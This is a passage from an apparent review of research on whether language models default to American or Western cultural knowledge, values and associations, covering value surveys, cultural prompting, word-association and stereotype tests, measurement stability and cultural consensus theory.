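The high correctness scores are less impressive than they look, because a statement could be correct without being specific to the culture. In Arabic, 83% of the statements about Egypt were correct, but the judges considered only 13% of them specific to Egypt.

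The statements sometimes helped other models, which is better evidence of real knowledge. Adding Arabic statements to the prompt raised a small Qwen2.5 model's score from 49% to 60% on a multiple-choice test about everyday life in Arab countries. But the average gain across all the models in the experiment was only 0.4 percentage points.

GPT-4o usually did better in English than in the local language, though not on coherence for Japan or Indonesia. MBZUAI's *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), a university article about the study, suggests that multilingual models organise parts of the world through "an English-centered representational layer". But Tonga and colleagues examined only what GPT-4o wrote, not its internal vectors, and it may simply write better in English. Their method measures knowledge, but it can't show whether the model defaults to American or Western culture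 when no country is given, because every prompt named one.

### Describing a culture

A model can contain a lot of information about a country and still emphasise the wrong things. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared what models include when describing a culture with what its own people consider central to it.

The human data came from an existing survey of people in Italy, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil and India. Respondents answered in their own words when asked which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture they considered most important. A Google model then sorted the answers into 11 categories, such as cuisine, religious rituals and sports. Buildings and other physical places were the top category in every country and averaged 45% of the labels, followed by customs with 14% and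 cuisine with 7%. In France, cuisine reached 14% and communication 10%. The word "artifacts" in the question may have steered people towards temples and monuments.

The researchers wrote 85 prompts about a country's culture and ran each one five times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Another program marked which of the 11 categories each reply mentioned. They then compared each category's share of the models' mentions with its share in the human answers.

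GPT-4o and Claude matched people less well in countries culturally further from the United States. Gemini showed no clear trend. GPT-4o was the closest match to people in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini was the closest in the other six countries. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues describe this as a "Western-centric calibration" in some of the models.

The scoring alone could produce part of such a pattern. A long reply that mentions every category counts once for each, so a model that writes encyclopedic descriptions gives all the categories similar shares. A model that gave all 11 categories equal shares for every country, using no information about any of them, would have a cosine similarity with the human answers (one of the study's measures) of about 0.68 for France but only 0.50 for Japan, because Japanese people's answers concentrate more on buildings. Even shares can't be the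 whole explanation, though, since the same human answers produced no trend for Gemini.

The researchers subtracted the human shares from each model's shares and found that the three models' errors correlated at about 0.97. They infer that the models share a bias from their training data. But subtracting the same human figures each time raises the correlation. If three models each spread their mentions evenly, their errors would correlate at exactly 1. The models do seem to underrate buildings in the same way, but the 0.97 correlation exaggerates how much else they have in common.

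The study measures what models know, especially which parts of that knowledge they put first. Like the study of everyday sequences, it always named the country, so it didn't test which cultural profile models default to when no country is given. The United States was not among its nine countries, so the trend for GPT-4o and Claude fits a Western lean better than a specifically American one.

### Questions with the country left out

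The answers to some factual questions, such as the legal drinking age, vary by country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models 44 such questions in 12 languages without specifying a country. In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer in 50% of replies on average, though it would be right for the countries concerned only 26% of the time.

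This test measures which knowledge a model offers rather than how much it has. In many replies, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. In 6.5% of replies, it gave the American answer instead of the local one.

On the English questions, the models favoured American answers over those for Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. This is unusually direct evidence that they default to American culture rather than to Western culture in general. Population may explain some of this preference, since Mor-Lan and colleagues found that, among countries sharing a language, models generally favour the more populous ones.

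### Answering a survey

Surveys are the most common way to study a model's values, because human answers already exist for many countries. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) used a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who described national cultures with six scores. The scores measure acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (roughly, a preference for achievement over care), avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence.

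Each score comes from the average answers to four questions. For individualism, the formula is

individualism = 35 × (*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35 × (*m*₉ − *m*₆) + constant

Here *m*₁ is the average answer to question 1, on how important it is for a job to leave time for personal life. The other terms are the average answers on job security (*m*₄), interesting work (*m*₆) and having a job that family and friends respect (*m*₉). Answers range from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, of little or no importance. The score therefore rises when people value personal time over security, and interesting work over a respected job.

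Luther and Brown told each of eight models that it was "an average person answering a survey question" and collected 50 sets of answers at the highest temperature setting. They then added up the differences between the model's six scores and those of each of six countries. A smaller total means a closer match:

| Model | United States | Japan | Iran | India | France | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
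| DeepSeek V3.1 | 52 | 252 | 154 | 168 | 153 | 258 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 255 | 202 | 187 | 205 | 237 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98 | 272 | 134 | 224 | 173 | 314 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 245 | 131 | 153 | 155 | 223 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 114 | 217 | 145 | 155 | 219 | 161 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 181 | 144 | 68 | 79 | 82 | 145 |
| GPT-4 | 195 | 111 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 121 |
| Mistral Large | 192 | 179 | 206 | 215 | 224 | 218 |

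Five of the eight models are closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1, from a Chinese company, is the closest match of all, and it resembles China least. Llama and GPT-4 are closest to Iran and furthest from the United States. Mistral is slightly closer to Japan than to the United States, but it is so far from all six countries that Luther and Brown don't count it as matching any.

The five models' results look American rather than broadly Western. France is the only other Western country in the table, and none of the models is close to it. Claude is further from France than from any other country listed. But the table doesn't include Britain, Canada or Australia, so we can't tell whether the default is specifically American or common to English-speaking countries.

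The distances also depend on an arbitrary choice of constant in each formula. Luther and Brown set each constant so that 50 was the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores in their experiment, including scores from prompts that named a country. One extreme result therefore shifts every model's score. The highest indulgence score came from Llama answering as a French person. Without it, every indulgence score would have been 9.8 points higher, and Llama's default would have been closest to France, by less than a point, instead of Iran. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 were closest to the United States by large margins, so those results are much more reliable than Llama's apparent resemblance to Iran.

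Nine of the questions ask about "the average person" rather than about values, for example whether the average person is happy. A model could answer these using facts about people, so the scores mix values with knowledge.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found a more uniform lean. They tested ten American and ten Chinese models on a questionnaire about moral priorities, such as loyalty and fairness, and on 19 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), a large cross-national survey, about whether actions such as divorce can be justified. On both surveys, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The WVS comparison excludes five models that refused some of its questions. Chinese models leaned slightly less towards Americans on the WVS, but this difference was only a tenth of the size of the lean.

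The moral questionnaire doesn't separate Chinese and American respondents well. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Some of the models' American lean here may therefore come from the human samples, but Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans more than the Chinese average did.

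Both studies tested GPT-4, with opposite results. Its answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people on the moral questionnaire, but closer to China's scores than to the United States' on Hofstede's measures. Haslett and colleagues give good evidence that models' stated values are closer to American than to Chinese ones, but they compared only two countries, so they can't tell whether the default is American or Western.

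Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on a map of countries built from ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression. The models clustered among Western countries. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with five models from Meta, Google and OpenAI that anyone can download, and concluded that the earlier findings extend to them.

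### Naming a culture in the prompt

A *cultural prompt* tells the model to answer as a member of a named culture. Luther and Brown changed their instruction to "an average person from France", for example, and did the same for the other five countries. Added up over the six countries, the distance between a model's answers and the country it was supposed to represent fell for seven of the eight models. The reduction ranged from 4% for GPT-4.1 to about 24% for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral. For Llama, the distance rose by 38%. (Their own percentages for each model differ because they divide by the distance after prompting instead of before.)

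The prompts helped most for India, where the models' combined distance fell by 22%, followed by Japan (19%) and China (17%). They made the match slightly worse for Iran and 14% worse for France. When answering as French people, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that the United States dominates the models' picture of the West.

GPT-5's scores for individualism suggest how this happens. It scored 88 as an American and 92 as a French person, but 13 as an Iranian, 9 as an Indian, −1 as a Chinese person and −4 as a Japanese person. The model seems to divide the world into individualist and collectivist countries, with little in between. Its score changed a lot when it was prompted to answer as a Japanese person, but its distance from Japan only fell from 255 to 253. Mistral's answers changed too little on some questions. Its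 score for avoiding uncertainty was the same for five of the six countries as when no country was specified.

Even telling a model that it was American could increase its distance from the United States, as it did for DeepSeek V3.1, whose distance rose from 52 to 98.

Role-play may be part of the problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of mentioning a country, using 101 WVS questions and 13 country-language combinations. Either the user says "I am from" the country, the model has to answer as if it were from there, or the model has to predict how someone from there would answer.

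The gap between a model's answer and the distribution of people's answers is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country.

| Model | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
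| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude. GPT-5.4 evidently has more information about people's values in these countries than it uses when told to speak as one of them. A model's poor imitation of a culture is therefore weak evidence that it lacks information about that culture.

Most of the gap still remained. GPT-5.4's fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. But the number of replies in the study works out to one per question for each model, prompt and country, and a single answer can't match a divided population. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, the best possible answer, "yes", still leaves a gap of 0.4. So some of the remaining gap comes from disagreement among people rather than a mistake by the model.

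The prompts worked best on religion, where GPT-5.4 largely put the countries in the right order. They worked worst on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 predicted far too much trust among Indian respondents and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and small for Britain, Canada and the United States. For those three, Qwen's predictions were further from people's answers than the answers it gave when no country was named. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models' answers needed less adjustment for these countries. If so, the models' default values are close to those of several English-speaking countries, not only the United States.

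## Do association tests and direct questions agree, and how stable is each?

On value surveys, Chinese companies' models mostly answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. On word associations, Alibaba's Qwen leans towards the United States or China depending on the metric. Both results could be right, because a model's associations and its stated values are different things. But either could be an artefact of how the researchers asked.

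Nobody appears to have compared a cultural association test with a value survey on the same models. The closest evidence comes from studies of grammar, stereotypes and everyday concepts.

### A word's probability and an answer about the word

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of finding out what a model has learned. A researcher can give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of *are* and *is* as the next word, or quote the phrase in a question and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

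The two methods would agree in a perfect model but may not agree in a real one, because in direct questioning the text before the answer is a question about a sentence. The model may have learned that *keys* takes *are* and still not apply this when it answers the question.

Hu and Levy tested six models from Google and OpenAI on four tasks. In the simplest, the models predicted the last word of a sentence. In the others, they chose the likelier of two endings (an archer releases an *arrow* or an *interview*), judged whether a sentence was good English, and picked the better of two sentences. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Direct measurements and prompted answers agreed less as the task became less like predicting a word, and as the prompt became less direct.

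All six models date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones follow instructions much better, so the size of the gap is now mainly of historical interest. But as Hu and Levy concluded from it, a poor answer to a question still doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

Their argument applies only partly to word associations. When the task is to predict the next word, the direct probability can serve as the standard because it is the model's prediction by definition, but associations have no such standard. In ordinary text, the most probable words after *red* include things that are red, such as *car*, which is why Dai and colleagues used a sentence about what people think of when *red* is mentioned. That sentence is already a kind of question about a word. If candidate scoring and repeated sampling disagree about a model, neither is automatically correct.

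### Stereotypes that show up in association tasks

The methods' results differ most clearly on stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 standard tests of prejudice. One test used questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

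They then gave it a word association test modelled on the Implicit Association Test. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, half of them about careers, say, and half about family. The model has to write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each word. The score is

bias = (share of career words paired with Ben) + (share of family words paired with Julia) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. In one run with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned *boy* to five of seven sciences and *girl* to five of seven arts subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it paired all eight pleasant words with *white* and all eight unpleasant words with *black*, for a score of 1.

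Bai and colleagues ran 21 such tests on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, and found bias on average in 19 of them. Some of the strongest results came from the words *black* and *white*, while African names produced smaller scores. *Black* and *white* also have associations as colours, so those scores probably overstate the models' associations with people. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) also reports that newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1, show little stereotyping when asked directly but marked stereotypes in association tasks.

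### How much of the gap comes from forced choices

The association test is less direct than the standard tests, and it also requires the model to choose one of two names for every word. In the question about the unemployed people, the model can decline to choose.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed that adding a neutral option can change the result. An earlier study had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in one country and in another, and concluded that the model values some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair when it had one.

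Bai and colleagues found something similar within their own study. They gave the models small decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when asked a yes-or-no question about one person at a time. Some of the difference between "explicit" and "implicit" bias may therefore come from the difference between free and forced choices. Forced choices also don't measure how strong a preference is, so a model that slightly prefers *boy* for every science can get the same score as one that strongly prefers it.

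Free association is less exposed to this problem because the model can reply with any word. Models also rarely refuse association tasks. In the study by Bai and colleagues, they refused a fifth of the decisions but none of the word associations.

The associations did have some connection with decisions. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in its association score. However, GPT-4 made the decision with its own word pairings already in the text, which could have strengthened the link.

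Bai and colleagues also compared the association scores with a version of the Word Embedding Association Test, using OpenAI's embedding models because GPT-4's own vectors aren't public. The correlation was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 for averages over each stereotype. Averaging evidently removes a lot of noise, so the two methods agree better about which stereotypes are strong than about the result of any single prompt.

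### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which companies call *reasoning*. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated 15 of the stereotype tests with and without reasoning. The table shows the average bias score.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
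| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The same Claude model lost more than two thirds of its measured bias when the researchers switched reasoning on. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so other differences could explain part of the drop. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since.

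Apsel and Jones then tested words that have nothing to do with social groups. People rate *cause* and *restore* as neutral, but writers tend to use *cause* with bad things, such as damage, and *restore* with good ones, such as peace. The models tended to pair words like *cause* with unpleasant words and words like *restore* with pleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that companies emphasise in training, which cover stereotypes but not whether a word like *cause* usually appears with bad things.

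If they are right, reasoning should have little effect on most cultural associations, because companies have no reason to train a model not to link *red* with luck. Reasoning might still change responses to cues about nations, religions or the sexes. The cultural association studies described so far used models without reasoning, so this is a guess.

### The same concepts measured by different tasks

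Stereotypes are a special case because companies try to suppress them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) looked for disagreement between tasks where nobody had a reason to suppress any answers. It used 30 concepts, 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians.

The researchers measured how people relate these concepts in three ways. Belgian students listed the features of each concept in Dutch. Americans chose which of two concepts was more similar to a third, and other Americans rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. From each task, the researchers built a map on which similar concepts lie close together. They then rotated and rescaled one map to fit another as closely as possible and calculated how much of the layout the two maps shared, from 0 to 1. They did the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.

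| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing features and choosing the more similar | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Listing features and rating pairs | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Choosing the more similar and rating pairs | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

People's maps agreed well even though the groups differed in language and country. The map from GPT-3's ratings differed from the rest. The map from its feature lists matched the map from people's ratings at 0.89, far better than it matched the map from GPT-3's own ratings. GPT-3 would therefore have seemed to organise these concepts much as people do to a researcher who used only its feature lists, but not to one who used only its ratings.

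GPT-3 is obsolete, and it may just have been bad at rating pairs. Step-by-step reasoning brought the maps closer to people's, but it improved agreement between tasks in only some of the models Suresh and colleagues tried. The human ratings were also averages over ten people, which smooths out individual quirks. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a single task as a measurement of "the model's concepts".

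Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) make a similar comparison with gender stereotypes in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*. They built three types of word network for humans and for each of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first type links cues to free associations from the Small World of Words and the LLM World of Words. The second links each word to the words in its definition. The third links words by relations such as synonym or opposite.

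To measure bias, they simulated a signal spreading through each network from a word such as *man*. At each step, a word keeps half its signal and passes the rest to its neighbours. If *doctor* ends up with 0.3 when the signal starts at *man* and 0.2 when it starts at *woman*, the network links *doctor* more closely with *man*. They repeated this for five pairs of gender words and 172 words connected with stereotypes about character, home and career, arts and sciences, and professions.

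In the human networks, the bias on all four topics was stronger in free associations than in definitions or relations. The models showed no consistent pattern. In Llama's definitions, for instance, professions as a group were closer to men and character traits as a group were closer to women, even those stereotypically linked to the other sex.

Abramski and colleagues infer that structured knowledge helps to regulate bias in people but not in these models. The human data don't quite support that comparison, because the associations came from volunteers while the definitions and relations came from WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by specialists. A dictionary's definition of *nurse* will leave out women regardless of what its editors associate with nurses. The models wrote their own definitions, and they answered some requests poorly, such as by giving *table* as the opposite of *chair*,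 so their network of relations partly consisted of associations. The study does show that a bias in a model's free associations may shrink, grow or reverse in its definitions, at least in two small models from 2023 and 2024.

### Three assumptions behind value surveys

Two methods can't agree reliably if each gives different results after small changes. Khan and colleagues tested three assumptions that researchers often make when they give models value surveys: that the results are stable, that a model's leanings on some issues predict its leanings on others, and that a prompt can steer a model toward a given culture. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

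The stability test used 180 survey questions and varied only their presentation, either by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries. But that figure only measures differences between countries, and people's answers also depend somewhat on how a survey presents the options. A fairer comparison would include how far people's answers move when the order is reversed.

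They also tested stability indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated which letter they preferred. When the model gave its reasons first, its preference for a long-term over a short-term outlook changed by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Calling the model a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager also shifted this preference. Ratings of letters about unequal power changed much less. It is doubtful how much these preferences reflect culture, since a long-term outlook may simply suit a job application.

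The second assumption, which Khan and colleagues call *extrapolability*, is that a model that resembles a country on a few issues will resemble it on the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire for the countries assigned to it. They then grouped the countries by all six of Hofstede's scores, and again by only some of them. When the second grouping used few scores, it matched the first little better than chance. The same was true of the countries' real scores, so the failure isn't peculiar to language models. For example, knowing how individualist a country is doesn't reveal much about its attitude to indulgence.

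To test *steerability*, Khan and colleagues prompted the models to answer as people from 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.1 times the average distance between two countries. With a second prompt that software had tuned on half of the questions, the ratio was still 1.9. They conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model is.

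Part of this distance probably arises because a single answer can't match a population's average. If two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a question with four options, they are 0.10 apart, but no single answer comes closer than 0.12 to either. So even a model with perfect information about both would appear further from each country than the countries are from each other. This can hardly explain a factor of six, but it could explain much of the 1.9.

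### The noise-to-signal ratio

Khan and colleagues showed that survey results can move. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure whether they move too much to be useful. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind Tao and colleagues' map of self-expression and secular values. For each model *m* and question *q*, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio(*m*, *q*) = [σ_seed(*m*, *q*) + σ_prompt(*m*, *q*)] ÷ σ_culture(*q*)

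Each σ is a standard deviation. The first, σ_seed, measures how much the model's answer varies over ten repeats of the same prompt. The second, σ_prompt, measures how much it varies over 30 versions of the instructions, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". The third, σ_culture, measures how much the 12 models' average answers to the question differ.

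Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.3 across repeats and 0.9 across rewordings, and the standard deviation of the models' averages is 1.5. The ratio of noise to variation between models is then (0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 1.5 = 0.8. If the ratio is above 1, the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models, so one run of the survey isn't enough to tell that model reliably from the others.

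Two models refused some questions completely, which left 117 usable model-question pairs. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of them (42%), and the median was 0.87. The table shows eight of the models, with their positions on the map under the neutral tone.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions above 1 | Self-expression | Secular values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 1.81 | 3.96 |
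| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.34 | 4 of 8 | refused | refused |
| Yi 6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 | 3.28 | 0.53 |

Larger or more expensive models do not necessarily give more stable answers. GPT-4o was much noisier than its smaller version under the same procedure. Claude's ratios are minimum values because the researchers could not vary the random seed through Anthropic's interface and recorded Claude's variation over repeats as zero.

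The name σ_culture is misleading, because the quantity measures the spread between models and uses no human data. If every model's average answer to a question lay between 8 and 9, and one country's average were 2, a model whose answers varied by a point would have a ratio above 1, but its answers would still be far from that country's average. A high ratio therefore casts doubt on comparisons between models, but not necessarily on comparisons between models and people.

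Answers can also be unsteady when the ratio is low. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different number from its original answer in 25 of 29 reworded prompts. The ratio for that question was fairly low in most models, partly because several always answered 10.

Small changes to a question's wording also affect the results. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God", the median ratio was 1.45, the highest of any question. When they used the survey's original wording, about how important God is, it fell to 0.95.

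### Why a shared lean can be firmer than one model's position

Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. But all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expressive half, where the Western countries are concentrated.

These findings are compatible because they concern questions of different precision. Under the neutral tone, Mistral's self-expression score is 3.66. Even if the whole shift had been towards survival, the score would still have been about 1.25, on the same side of the middle. To say which country Mistral is closest to, a researcher needs its position to within a fraction of a unit. To say which half it is in, an error of two units may do no harm. (Claude, at 1.28, has less room. On average, though, the friendly and combative tones pushed the models further towards self-expression.)

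Averaging also reduces error, because errors that differ from model to model partly cancel. The ten models' average self-expression score, 2.97, is therefore more certain than any one model's score. The models don't lean as consistently in one direction on the other axis, where six fall on the secular side and four on the traditional side.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share. Every model answered the same ten questions in English, and many companies train on similar text, so ten models in the same half are much weaker evidence than ten independent measurements. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the lean reflects the survey as much as the models' training data. They point out that AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, showed no sign of moving towards Arab countries. But AceGPT refused to answer the question on national pride, so it had no valid position on the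 map, and the refusal doesn't show where it would have been.

The lean is also broader than "American". The survey results support the claim that these models tend towards self-expression, but not a ranking of which is the most American.

Dai and colleagues also ran the four-group association test on two of these models, though they used the base versions. Qwen2.5 7B is clearly in the self-expressive half of the survey map, while which way its associations lean depends on the metric. Llama 3.1 8B had the clearer American lean in its associations, but it has no position on the survey map because it refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. This is too little evidence to establish whether the methods agree, but it does suggest that a value survey is a poor substitute for an association test.

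### Which checks association tests have passed

The stereotype tests have the best record of stability. The average bias remained when Bai and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt, shuffled the words, replaced some with synonyms and had a model write further versions.

Cultural association tests have had fewer checks. Candidate scoring needs no random draws, so repeating it with the same model and sentence should give the same ranking. Repeated sampling is random, and its results depend heavily on temperature. There is little evidence on how rewording affects either method, because the scores Dai and colleagues report come from one sentence per language and the LLM World of Words comes from one prompt. The choice of metric changed the result for Qwen. Extrapolability is untested because the cues favour basic vocabulary.

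The noise-to-signal ratio could be adapted to these tests with one change. Researchers who want to know whether a model is closer to Americans than to Britons should put the gap between the two scores in the denominator, instead of the spread between models:

noise-to-gap ratio = (σ_seed + σ_wording + σ_people) ÷ (size of the average gap between the two groups' scores)

The three standard deviations describe how much the gap varies. To estimate σ_wording, the researcher would run the test with ten or twenty versions of the sentence, such as "The word 'red' makes people think of". To estimate σ_people, the researcher would redraw the human respondents at random and score the model again. With candidate scoring, σ_seed is zero. Tracking the gap is better than tracking the separate scores, because a new wording might lower both the American and British scores by five points and leave the gap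 unchanged.

The table applies this to Llama's published scores for position-weighted recall at *K* = 20. The gaps come from those scores, but the noise values, 2 points for wording and 3 for people, are invented.

| Comparison | Gap | Noise-to-gap ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and China | 18.5 points | 0.27 |
| United States and United Kingdom | 6.6 points | 0.76 |
| United Kingdom and Oceania | 2.2 points | 2.27 |

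With this much noise, the contrast with China would be reliable, the contrast with Britain would be uncertain, and the contrast between Britain and Oceania would be meaningless. If the noise were twice as large, the contrast with Britain would be meaningless too.

A low ratio would show only that the gap is steady. Unequal samples or a harder list of Chinese candidates could still produce the same misleading gap every time. Nguyen and Ahmad make the same point about surveys, that a measurement must be reliable to be valid but can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

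## Do models reproduce what a culture shares, or a flattened version of it?

An average answer doesn't show that people share a view. Suppose a group answers a question on a scale from 1 to 4. If half choose 2 and half choose 3, they nearly agree and the average is 2.5. If half choose 1 and half choose 4, they are deeply divided, but the average is still 2.5. A model could match that average without reproducing anything the group has in common.

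A model can flatten culture by portraying people within a country as agreeing more than they do, or different countries as more alike than they are. Word associations sampled from models vary little, which looks like flattening within a group. Testing for this properly requires a measure of how much people agree, which anthropologists have had since the 1980s.

### Cultural consensus theory

An anthropologist who interviews people about their culture often doesn't know the right answers or who is well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed that the anthropologist can infer both from the pattern of agreement between people. They reasoned that tennis players will agree about the rules of tennis more than people who have never played, because the players know the same rules and the others are guessing.

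In the theory, a person's *competence* is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess among the *L* options. Two people with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ therefore give the same answer with probability

*m* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) ÷ *L*

The researcher observes *m*, the share of questions on which the two agree, and rearranges the formula to remove the effect of guessing:

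corrected agreement = (*L* × *m* − 1) ÷ (*L* − 1) = *D*₁*D*₂

Romney and colleagues tried this on students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Students A and B gave the same answer to 27 of the 40, or 0.675, so their corrected agreement is 2 × 0.675 − 1 = 0.35. The *agreement matrix* for four of the students is:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
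| B | 0.35 | – | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.70 | – | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – |

If the theory is right, each number is the product of two competences, so four competences should roughly reproduce the whole matrix. The best-fitting competences are 0.36 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.76 for C and 0.12 for D. For B and C, 0.90 × 0.76 is 0.68, close to the observed 0.70. The students' scores, adjusted for guessing, were 0.35, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.25, so the method correctly identified B and C as the two who knew most without using the answer key.

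The matrix also shows whether the group shares one set of answers. Its *eigenvalues* measure how much of the agreement each independent pattern accounts for. When everyone draws on the same knowledge, one pattern accounts for nearly all the agreement. The first eigenvalue is then several times the second (researchers often require a ratio of at least 3), and nobody's competence is negative. For all 41 students who took the test, the first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second was 2.71, a ratio of about 5.

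The *consensus answer* to a question is the most probable one after giving more weight to the answers of more competent people. Suppose someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with a competence of 0.2 answers "false". Including lucky guesses, the first person is right 90% of the time and the second 60%. The probability of getting these two replies is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the answer is "true" and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 if it is "false", so "true" has a probability of 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%.

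With all 41 students, the method recovered every correct answer but one. Most of the students wrongly believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, so the consensus answer was Burton. That is an error in a quiz, but an anthropologist may want to know about this kind of shared belief.

The theory assumes that one set of answers applies to everyone in the group, that people answer independently of one another, and that the questions are about equally hard. Romney and colleagues found that it tolerates unequal difficulty well. The other two assumptions matter more, as their data from a Guatemalan town show. Twenty-four residents agreed closely on which of 27 diseases are contagious, and the first pattern in their answers accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When 23 residents sorted the same diseases by whether they need hot or cold medicine, the figures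 were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first pattern. Each disease still has a majority answer (12 of the 23 thought diabetes does not need cold medicine), but Romney and colleagues conclude that the residents share no coherent set of beliefs about this.

### Inflated, missing and invented consensus

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to language models. They asked ten models how someone from each of ten countries would answer 146 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), which they grouped into twelve topics. Five of the countries have little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), and five have more (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). Each model answered six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

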